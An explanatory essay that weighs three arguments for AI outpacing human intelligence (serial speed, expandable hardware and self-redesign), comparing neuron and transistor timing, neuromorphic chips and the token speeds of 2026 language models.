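# Three reasons AI might outpace human intelligence: serial speed, expandable computation and self-redesign

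## What are the three reasons, and what would each have to show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do work that requires thought when people do it. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that if such machines reach the human level, they will surpass it, possibly by a long way. A machine far beyond that level is usually called a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills.

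People often give three reasons for expecting AI to outpace human intelligence. Electronic circuits work faster than nerve cells. A machine's owner can give it more computation, which nobody can do for a brain. And a machine able to redesign itself might build new mental structure faster than evolution built ours. These are different sorts of claim, so evidence for one may not support the others.

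### Fast cooks and many cooks

Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step depends on the last. Suppose one cook takes sixty minutes to make dinner. The first forty go on chopping, which is parallel work because any number of people can share it. The other twenty go on a sauce, which is serial work because each step needs the result of the one before. Ten cooks can finish the chopping in four minutes, but the sauce still takes twenty, so dinner takes twenty-four. One cook who does everything ten times as fast finishes in six.

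*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the general rule, known as Amdahl's law. If workers can share a fraction f of a job, then n workers speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). For the dinner, f is two thirds, so ten cooks speed up the job by a factor of 2.5, and a thousand cooks would speed it up by a factor of just under 3.

If ten cooks each make a separate dinner, a kitchen that used to produce one dinner an hour now produces ten. Its throughput, the total work completed per unit of time, has risen tenfold, but its latency, the delay before any one dinner is ready, has not changed. Someone who claims that a machine "thinks faster" can mean either, and this ambiguity causes disputes. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, rejects comparing a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate and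 proposes comparing total arithmetic instead.

The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 kilos of onions by a price of 0.80 a kilo. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does per second. A token is the unit of text that a language model (the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots) reads or writes. It is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word recipe is roughly 400 tokens. An optimisation process is anything that searches possible designs and reliably finds ones that random choice would almost never hit. A cook who changes one thing in a recipe each week, and keeps the change if the guests ask for seconds, is running one. Natural selection is another example, although no one directs it.

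### The arguments

The argument from serial speed, in its strongest short form:

1. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, at most a few hundred a second. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can switch billions of times a second.
2. Circuits can do what a brain does when it thinks, without needing so many extra steps in sequence that the difference disappears.
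3. So thinking of human quality could run far faster on a machine than in a head.
4. A mind of human quality that thinks far faster will outdo any human at intellectual work.

The serial speed argument starts from the fact that transistors switch much faster than neurons. This gap is easy to measure, but two other claims matter more, and both need evidence. The first is that thinking can be done in few enough consecutive steps. This is hard to establish because neuroscientists don't agree on how much circuitry it takes to reproduce a single neuron's "decision" to fire. The second is that intellectual work is limited mainly by thinking time, rather than by waiting for physical processes such as experiments.

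The argument from expandable computation:

1. The size of the skull, the body's energy supply and the delay along nerve fibres all limit a brain, and nobody can add much to one that is already at work.
2. Whoever runs a machine can buy or rent more hardware for it, up to physical limits far above anything biological.
3. A thinking machine can turn the extra hardware into better thinking, or into more of it.
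4. So a machine that matches a human on some amount of hardware will surpass humans on a larger amount.

The argument from expandable computation is about resources, and so partly about money. The physical room for expansion is very large. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from the research group AI Impacts, reproduces a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that calculates how big a single thinking system can be if a signal must cross it and return within ten milliseconds. The limit is about a tenth of a cubic metre for nerve fibres and about the size of a dwarf planet for signals at the speed of light. That room is easy to establish, but the argument has to show that hardware converts into intelligence at a decent rate. There is reason to doubt that it always does, because some steps in a task can't start until others finish, however much hardware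 is available.

The argument from self-redesign:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence, and it works without foresight, keeping a change only if the change pays at once.
2. A designer who can plan several changes together can reach designs that selection would find slowly or never.
3. A machine good enough at designing AI could redesign itself, or build its own successor.
4. The improved machine is a better designer, and better by enough to keep the next round from being smaller or slower than the last.
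5. So the process runs far past human intelligence, and does so quickly.

People call this loop recursive self-improvement, and the hypothesised runaway case an intelligence explosion. But feedback does not always run away. A microphone near a loudspeaker may howl or only ring for a moment, depending on how much of the sound comes back on each pass. The argument has to show that each improvement contributes enough to the next for the process to run away. Comparing a chip with a brain at a single moment cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how the rate of improvement changes as improvement continues.

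The arguments can also be combined, which makes it easy to lose track of which one supports a given conclusion. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". In Sotala's description of a speed explosion, digital researchers design a faster computer, move onto it, and design the next one in less time, until they hit some bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build a computer. The researchers never get any cleverer, so the loop depends only on serial speed and feedback.

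### Where the arguments come from

All three reasons appear, at least in outline, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The paper is famous for the argument from self-redesign: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity will design better machines than they can. Good also made a version of the resource argument. He allowed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a poor investment, but argued that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he gave no reason for the factor of two.

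Good was more careful about speed than many people who came after him. He expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he did not conclude that they would think a million times better. He raised the main objection to the speed argument himself, which is that the brain does so much at once that a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well to compete. He qualified this objection too, because reliable components might need far fewer operations than unreliable neurons do.

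*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) includes all three reasons in a longer list of advantages that minds in general might have over human ones. It calls them "massive serialism", the ability to add and absorb new hardware, and recursive self-enhancement. To illustrate the hardware advantage, Yudkowsky noted that human ancestors took about five million years to gain a roughly sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity relative to other primates. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This comparison covers only the amount of capacity and leaves out what evolution did with it, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more software than hardware. He also conceded that the brain's raw computing power was then far beyond any supercomputer's, and warned that the known strengths of computer programs might not carry over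 to real AI, any more than the typical traits of amoebas carry over to people.

Ten years later Sotala turned the list into a proper survey, with four groups of advantages that a digital mind might enjoy:

- Hardware: greater serial speed, more parallel power and more memory. Small margins count here, since a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and a motivational system without boredom or fatigue. A digital mind could try a change on thousands of copies of itself and delete the ones that turned out badly.
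- Co-operation: copying above all. A human needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and a copied mind needs only hardware to run on.
- Human handicaps: the biases and faulty rules of thumb that people bring to their reasoning and a machine might lack.

Copying belongs with expandable computation, because it uses up hardware. The rest of the co-operative group and the human handicaps are separate arguments, and the three reasons don't depend on them. Sotala's evidence for self-improvement includes a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of only about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. This is good evidence that software can have enormous room for improvement. It is weaker evidence that a machine could find the improvements, since human programmers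 found these, and on only one kind of problem.

Bostrom's 2014 book classified the kinds of superintelligence that might result, rather than their causes. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The guide compares the three types to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

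These forms only partly match the three reasons. Serial speed leads to a speed superintelligence. Extra hardware may allow more copies, which would make a collective, or one larger mind, which might be better in quality. Self-redesign could lead to any of the forms. Bostrom thought the differences would matter less in the long run because each kind could eventually build the others. Still, speed has an advantage over numbers, since a fast worker can do ten jobs in turn, while ten slow workers cannot speed up one long chain of steps. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It considers a group's variety of knowledge as a possible exception, but decides that a single fast mind could have that variety too.

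The most widely read recent statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, starts from an estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. It then adds the advantages of copying and not needing sleep, and treats improvements in the quality of thought as a further gain. A footnote explains that the estimate concerns what physics permits and does not predict what simulating a real neuron would take.

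### What all three take for granted

Speed and expandable computation multiply what a machine can already do, so they don't help if it can't do the relevant thinking. A pocket calculator is better at sums than any human, and anyone can buy a thousand more, but nobody expects a thousand calculators to prove a new theorem.

For self-redesign, the counterpart of the calculator is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. When a programmer runs it on its own code, it makes some improvements and then stops. Yudkowsky ranked such systems lowest on his scale of self-improvement, because a fixed set of routines can make no more improvements once it has used up the opportunities it can detect. He also said that self-improvement follows from having a reasonably intelligent machine and is not an easy way to get one.

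The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement includes the same condition in its last lines, where computers overtake people at a kind of calculation soon after people work out how to make computers do it at all. So the arguments apply only once a machine can do some kind of thinking about as well as a person, and they are reasons to expect that it will not stay at that level for long. A machine might meet this condition in mathematics years before it does in running a business, and pass people in the first field while it still trails them in the second.

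### Possible, likely, near

People in this debate tend to conflate three conclusions: that minds far beyond the human are physically possible, that somebody will probably build them, and that this will happen soon. In 2002, Yudkowsky separated them by asking readers to judge the advantages of minds in general first, and then to consider separately whether any particular approach could achieve those advantages, or achieve them "in less than fifty years".

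The serial speed argument supports almost only the claim that AI could outpace human intelligence. If the argument works, it rules out the idea that the human brain is near a natural ceiling. Expandable computation also supports that claim, and it does more to show that the outcome is likely, because once a human-level machine exists, someone only has to buy more computing power. But the outcome's likelihood also depends on premises that none of the three arguments supply. Someone has to build the human-level machine, and no law, war, shortage or deliberate decision can get in the way.

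Of the three reasons, only self-redesign concerns the pace of AI progress, and it applies only once a machine can do the design work. It doesn't help predict when that will happen. Sotala found that the speed of events afterwards would depend heavily on how hardware was growing at the time and on how easy the minds were to modify.

People have nevertheless used hardware to predict dates for sixty years. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Bostrom extrapolated Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and concluded that hardware equal to a human brain would probably exist before 2025 and perhaps as early as 2004. He added that superintelligence also needs software, and that the law probably lost its predictive power after about fifteen years. Partly on those grounds, he made the case for expecting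 superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Good's machine did not arrive by his date, which counts against his timing but hardly weakens his argument that such a machine could exist.

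## How much faster are electronic circuits than neurons?

Electronic components are millions of times faster than the corresponding parts of nerve tissue. The speed advantage is probably smaller for a circuit that does a neuron's whole job, but its size is less certain. Any estimate has to start with what happens when one neuron passes a signal to another.

### One step in the brain

A neuron has branching inputs called dendrites, a cell body, and an output fibre called an axon. Signals from other neurons push the voltage across its outer membrane up or down. The membrane stores charge and leaks it, so the voltage takes time to build. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which runs down the axon to the synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it releases chemicals that start the same process in the next cell.

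A signal crosses a synapse in less than 0.5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), according to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, a review by Budd and Kisvárday (2012). A quiet neuron takes at least 5 to 10 milliseconds to build up to a spike, and one that background activity has already brought close to its threshold takes 1 to 5. The spike itself lasts about 0.27 milliseconds in the fastest-firing kind of human cortical neuron.

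A spike's speed along an axon depends on the axon's thickness and on myelin, a fatty sheath that insulates many of the longer fibres. Fibres within a patch of cortex are mostly bare and carry spikes at 0.1 to 0.6 metres a second, slower than walking pace. Fibres that run between cortical areas mostly have myelin and carry spikes at 1 to 10 metres a second, and the thickest are faster. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 metres a second in monkey cortex and about 50 in thick nerve fibres outside the brain. The longest fibres in a human brain are around 15 centimetres, so a spike takes 5 milliseconds to travel one at 30 metres a second and 150 milliseconds at 1 metre a second.

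Budd and Kisvárday estimate that the whole step from one cortical area to another takes at least about 10 milliseconds, based mostly on work in cats and monkeys. The figure is similar in mice, over a much shorter distance. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports that stimulating a mouse's hand with light produced activity in the brain's touch area after about 15 milliseconds and in the movement area 10 milliseconds later. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* reports a much shorter delay between a spike in one neuron and a spike in its partner, averaging 1.4 milliseconds at 36 °C.

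Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured the maximum firing rates of 92 human neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. The cells averaged 338 spikes a second over half a second, and the shortest gaps between spikes corresponded to a rate of 453 a second. The fastest cell sustained 641. These neurons belong to a specialised type that inhibits others, and most cortical neurons fire far less often. A common rough estimate of the average is one spike a second. But a neuron that rarely fires is not necessarily slow to respond.

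### One step in a circuit

A modern transistor switches in a few trillionths of a second. Processors run more slowly than that because a clock keeps their parts in step, and each clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors. At three billion cycles a second, each cycle lasts a third of a billionth of a second. Multiplying two decimal numbers takes several cycles.

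Signals in a copper cable travel at more than half the speed of light. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 million metres a second, which is nearly seven million times as fast as a neural spike travelling at 30 metres a second. Signals move more slowly through the very thin wires inside a chip, because the wires' resistance slows the rise in voltage at the far end, but they have much less distance to cover.

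### The 10,000-fold estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a transistor switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron spikes a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. They then allow for the possibility that a spike's strength changes along its route, with each change depending on the one before, so that a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to reproduce it. The machine can run a million such sequences a second, so it is still 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

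The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement explains the reason for this allowance. A hypothetical machine could record only which neurons are firing at each moment and use fixed circuitry to work out which will fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but it would probably be too crude to think as a brain does, because spikes rise and fall at different rates. It also couldn't learn, because its rules would be built into the wiring.

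Recordings by Wang and colleagues show that a hundred spikes a second is too low as a maximum. Using 453 spikes a second instead lowers the estimated speed advantage to about 2,200 times. But the length of a step matters more here than the firing rate. A 10-millisecond step between cortical areas again gives a hundred steps a second, while the 1.4-millisecond step between a pair of neurons reduces the advantage to about 1,400 times. A processor running at three billion cycles a second would triple each of these speed advantages.

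The estimate of 1,000 transistor operations per spike limits only how many operations must happen one after another. Some critics of the book objected that doing the work of a spike takes far more operations than that, and they are surely right about the total. A circuit that multiplies two low-precision decimal numbers contains around 20,000 transistors, and a faithful model of a neuron would need many multiplications. But most of those transistors work at the same time. Even if each of the 1,000 operations is a full clock cycle, there is room for about 125 multiplications in a row.

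The estimate is weaker in that it covers only passing a spike along. Yudkowsky and Soares say it excludes the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if this computation needed well over a thousand switches in series, because biology tends to do things in parallel. This is a reasonable guess, but no measurement supports it. The figure is also only a bound on what physics permits, so it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to think 10,000 times faster than its user.

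### The hundred-step rule

There is better evidence that quick thinking, at least, needs few steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made the argument in 1982. People can name a picture, or judge whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything. The brain therefore solves hard problems of vision and language in about a hundred time steps, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*. With the delays above, the number could be from 50 to 350, which hardly changes the argument.

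A conventional program that runs one instruction at a time can't do much in a hundred steps, so Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that the brain could not work like one. Its power has to come from doing many things at once, with around a hundred billion neurons and some ten thousand connections to each. He also calculated that a neuron firing a hundred times a second sends about five bits at a time, enough for one letter of the alphabet, so a single neuron can't send a complicated message.

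If a machine had enough hardware to update every neuron at once, and each update took a microsecond (a millionth of a second, or 1,000 cycles at a billion cycles a second), it would finish the hundred steps in a tenth of a millisecond and recognise the picture 5,000 times faster than a person. A single processor with the same clock speed, updating the neurons one at a time at a microsecond each, would take nearly 28 hours for each step and about 116 days to recognise the picture. A fast transistor is therefore no use for this purpose without an enormous amount of parallel hardware, and whether anyone has enough depends on how much computation the brain does in total.

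The rule also applies only to fast, practised tasks. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for around 700,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Nobody knows how many of those steps must happen in sequence, but slow reasoning seems much more likely than recognition to involve long chains in which each thought depends on the one before.

### Chips that run model neurons fast

Some neuromorphic circuits, which imitate neurons, run much faster than the neurons themselves. They allow a more direct comparison of speed than dividing one rate by another. The best-known examples are the BrainScaleS chips, developed as part of Europe's Human Brain Project. Most computer models of the brain calculate a neuron's voltage step by step, but BrainScaleS has a small analog circuit for each neuron, with a physical voltage that rises and falls as the neuron's would.

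The simplest model of a neuron, which *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) uses on a BrainScaleS prototype, is a single equation:

C · dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is the voltage it returns to without input, and I is the current coming in from other neurons. C is how much charge the membrane holds per volt, and g is how easily charge leaks out. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the circuit emits a spike and resets. The circuit's speed depends on C divided by g, which is about 10 milliseconds in the human cells that Wang and colleagues recorded. If an engineer picks components that make this ratio a thousand times smaller, the circuit behaves in the same way but a thousand times faster.

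*Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports a 10,000-fold speed-up for the first generation of the system, and *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports a 1,000-fold speed-up for the second. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), one second of running at the higher speed covers 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, of a network's activity.

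The networks are small, though. A second-generation chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. First-generation hardware fits up to 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses on one silicon wafer, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), and the installation described in 2017 had 20 wafer modules. That makes four million neurons at most, about 25,000 times fewer than in a human brain. With all neurons in use, each has only 220 synapses on average. Users can give a neuron up to 14,000 synapses, but only by using fewer neurons.

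The model neurons are also simplified. The equation treats a cell as a single voltage, with no branches, and leaves out the chemicals that spread beyond individual synapses and change how neurons respond. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes additional support in BrainScaleS for neurons with structured dendrites and for connections that change as the network learns. Even so, the chips show only that the basic electrical behaviour of neurons can run thousands of times faster than in life, not that a thinking network of human size could.

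Two well-known digital chips, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, simulate a million and 130,000 neurons respectively, but only at the pace of real ones. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the faster BrainScaleS circuits can't be slowed down enough to interact with the outside world in real time, because their large currents fill and drain their small capacitors too quickly. They suit experiments in which researchers want to watch a network develop over a long stretch of simulated time.

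### A neuron does more than switch

Neurons are more complex than their spike counts suggest. *Enhanced Release Probability without Changes in Synaptic Delay during Analogue–Digital Facilitation* notes that sensory systems can carry information in the exact timing of spikes as well as in their number. Human neurons seem to be good at this kind of timing. *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* reports that their spikes begin abruptly enough, by a threshold from earlier work, to follow inputs that vary up to 1,000 times a second, far faster than the cells usually fire. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes, which boost distant inputs on the way to the cell body.

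All this makes the gap smaller. Suppose a machine has to update each neuron every tenth of a millisecond to get the timing right, or 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. If each update takes 1,000 clock cycles in sequence, a circuit running at a billion cycles a second can do a million updates a second, which makes it 100 times faster than the brain rather than 10,000 times. The advantage would disappear only if every update took 100,000 cycles in sequence. This seems unlikely, because the branches of a dendrite all act at once and separate circuits could handle them at once too. Whether the right figure is 100 or 10,000 depends on facts about neurons that nobody has settled.

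### Larger machines have longer wires

A machine with enough parallel hardware to match a brain may fill a building, which would give its signals further to travel. Light would cross a machine a kilometre wide in 3.3 microseconds in a vacuum, or 5 in optical fibre, so a round trip by fibre would take 10 microseconds. A processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 10,000 cycles in that time. If every step of thought needed a round trip between opposite ends, the machine could manage at most 100,000 steps a second, however fast its transistors were.

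That is still a thousand times the brain's hundred steps a second between cortical areas. But a machine's size limits its speed. In the 10 milliseconds of one such step, light in fibre travels 2,000 kilometres. A machine that thinks s times faster than the brain has 1/s of that time, so if each step includes one trip across the machine, its parts can be at most 2,000/s kilometres apart. The limit is 2 kilometres for a thousandfold speed-up, 200 metres for a 10,000-fold speed-up and 2 metres for a millionfold speed-up. Bostrom's dwarf-planet figure came from a similar calculation at the brain's own speed, so a mind that large would think no faster than a person.

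These distances are overestimates, because they leave no time for computation and ignore delays from network equipment. But not every step has to involve the whole machine. Most connections in the brain are short, and a machine could likewise do most of its work locally and send results across the building only occasionally.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

The speed gap between transistors and neurons has barely grown in twenty years. In 2004, Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 billion in short bursts. Most chips that run large AI models are slower, at around 2 billion.

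Heat is the main limit on clock rates. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage. For decades, each smaller generation of transistors worked at a lower voltage, so manufacturers could raise the clock rate without making the chip much hotter. Voltages stopped falling this way in the mid-2000s, because transistors designed for still lower voltages leaked too much current when switched off. Since then, a faster clock has generally needed a higher voltage. Raising both the clock rate and the voltage by 20% increases switching power by about 73%, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove.

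Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors anyway, and used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. So the 10,000-fold estimate would have been about the same in 2005 as it is now, but a machine can now do far more at once.

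## How fast do AI systems think today?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so it can't make full use of parallel hardware when writing. In 2026, leading models write roughly 50 to 70 tokens a second in ordinary use. The fastest service for a model of that class reaches about 750, and a much smaller model hardwired into a chip reaches about 17,000.

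### The clock-speed objection

A language model consists of many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by large tables of weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and passes the result to the next layer. The main operation is matrix multiplication, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the time it takes to estimate how fast a model can write:

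1. The A100, an Nvidia chip for AI, runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, but it does nothing useful in one cycle. Fetching a number takes about 30 cycles from the nearest cache (a small store of fast memory on the chip) and 200 to 350 from the next.
2. These delays add up, and the chip also needs time to set up each job. Any matrix multiplication therefore takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles.
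3. A multiplication that small leaves most of the chip idle. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.
4. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds.
5. So the model can write about 50 tokens a second, which is not far from the speed at which people read.

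The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, so the limit applies to the speed of each user's answer, not to total throughput. The post concludes that the models of its time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

The post is right that a clock cycle is not a step of thought, since thousands of cycles pass before even a small multiplication finishes. Its figure of 50 tokens a second is less secure, because it assumes that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, which is how long one takes when the chip is busy, not the shortest time possible. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications needed for a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write 1,100 tokens a second, though most of an expensive chip's capacity would be wasted.

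The post dates from when Nvidia's newest AI chip was the H100, two generations ago. Its estimate still describes ordinary service quite well, but customers can now pay for much higher speeds. OpenAI reports in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol model can write up to 750 tokens a second in a special mode, up to 14 times faster than in the standard one, which puts the standard speed at about 54 tokens a second. The chip company Cerebras claims that the special mode is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Er, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, 2026), which puts Fable 5 at about 68.

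### Why memory sets the pace

A model uses its weights to generate every token. Most AI chips store the weights in separate memory beside the processor, so the chip has to move them to the processor each time.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is a convenient example because its specifications are public. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a series of reports from a chip-design conference, gives its top memory speed as 15.4 trillion bytes a second and its top arithmetic speed, for one-byte numbers, as 3.4 quadrillion FLOP/s. If the chip runs a model with 31 billion one-byte weights, it must read every weight to write each token for one user. It can do that about 500 times a second, which limits it to about 500 tokens a second. Each token also takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 62 billion FLOP, which the chip could do 55,000 times a second. Its arithmetic units would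 therefore be idle more than 99% of the time while the chip reads weights from memory.

One remedy is to serve many users at once. When a chip loads a weight, it can use it for a hundred users' tokens instead of one. Operators use this "batching" to get the most output from each chip, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency and TCO* explains, but it doesn't make any one answer faster. Operators therefore have little reason to go much beyond the speed that customers will accept. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second in its calculation of the world's capacity to run AI models.

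Other methods do make each answer faster, such as dividing the weights among many chips so that each chip reads only a small share. A group of 128 Jalapeño chips could in theory read a model with a trillion half-byte weights more than 2,000 times a second, though Tom's Hardware notes that real speeds are far lower. The chips also have to exchange results, which takes time.

Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which it can do because the predicted tokens are already available. If three predictions in a row are right, the large model has produced three tokens while reading its weights about once.

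### Chips that keep the weights close

Some chips hold the weights in memory on the processor itself, where reading them is far faster, but this memory takes up a lot of space. Cerebras therefore makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which other manufacturers cut dozens of chips. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reaches its maximum of 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, though only selected customers had access when the service began in August 2026. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a smaller model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on the same kind of hardware.

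Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX links 256 smaller chips in one rack. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured it at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. Tom's Hardware reports that this was the median of 50 requests, sent one at a time to a private system. The next-fastest public service reached 870, but it was also serving other customers, so the comparison favors Nvidia. The rack reached 10,996 in a demonstration by Nvidia, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure.

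The whole rack can read 40 quadrillion bytes a second, enough to read this model's weights more than a million times, so memory speed can't be what limits it to a few thousand tokens a second. The remaining delays probably come from running the layers in order and from the 350 billionths of a second a signal takes to pass between chips. Each chip holds only about 500 million bytes, so this fairly small model needs about 62 chips just to store its weights, and a large one needs more than a thousand.

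The start-up Taalas built the eight billion weights of the model Llama 3.1 8B into the circuitry of its HC1 chip. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens a second for each user, from a test in its own laboratory with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Journalists who tried the company's public chatbot got almost 16,000, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The article also lists speeds for the same model on other hardware, with about 230 tokens a second on Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras hardware.

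Taalas reached that speed with Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model far weaker than the leading ones. It also stores the model's weights in a very coarse number format, which makes the answers somewhat worse. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) points out that, apart from small adjustments, changing the model means manufacturing a new chip. The chipmaker AMD still agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026.

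Models now run faster on more conventional chips too. In October 2026, OpenAI released a fast mode for its newer GPT-6 Astra model that runs on Nvidia's general-purpose Blackwell chips. It writes up to eight times faster than the standard mode, according to the Nvidia blog post *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). The post gives no speed in tokens.

### Words per second

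At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 words a minute, or about 2.7 a second, as the recommended pace for narrating a presentation.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of narration speed | Source of the speed |
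|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard mode | about 54 | 40 | 15 | worked out from OpenAI's figures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 560 | 210 | OpenAI |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 2,600 | 960 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 12,750 | 4,800 | Taalas |

Silent reading is faster than speech. Zheng and Meister estimate its rate at 28 to 45 bits a second, or 5.6 to 9 words a second at their usual five bits per word. Many adults read more slowly, at around four words a second. So GPT-5.6 Sol at its fastest writes about 60 to 140 times faster than people read. Its advantage in reading is probably larger, because a model receives all of a document's words at once and can process them in parallel.

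### Why the factor is not 10,000

The previous section found that transistors are 10,000 times as fast as neurons, but the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol produces words only about 210 times as fast as a narrator. A narrator takes 375 milliseconds per word, enough time for about 37 steps of 10 milliseconds between areas of the cortex. A circuit that did each step 10,000 times faster would take 37 microseconds per word. GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 1,800 microseconds, nearly 50 times as long.

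Much of this difference comes from the design of AI hardware. The 10,000-fold estimate assumes that every neuron has its own circuit, with everything it needs already in place. An ordinary chip uses a limited number of multipliers to work through billions of weights in turn, and it has to fetch those weights from memory. The Taalas chip removes most of the fetching, and its factor is 4,800, about half the estimate. This close match is partly luck, because Llama 3.1 8B has fewer layers than a leading model, and so fewer steps to complete, and no one knows how its steps correspond to those in a brain.

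A commenter on the clock-speed post calculated that giving each of a large model's 175 billion weights its own multiplier would take as much silicon as about 310,000 H100 chips. Such a machine might run a brain-like network a million times faster than a brain, though another participant objected that its long wires would slow it down, as they would in any very large machine. The first commenter didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower chips that share their circuits among many jobs earn more money.

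### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure the speed of human behaviour in bits, a unit that works for any task. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A typist at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In an interview with The Transmitter, they explained that a typist could produce any one of around 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one.

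Slow fingers don't seem to explain the figure of 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, where competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking, one record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second. Other activities in the paper range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure.

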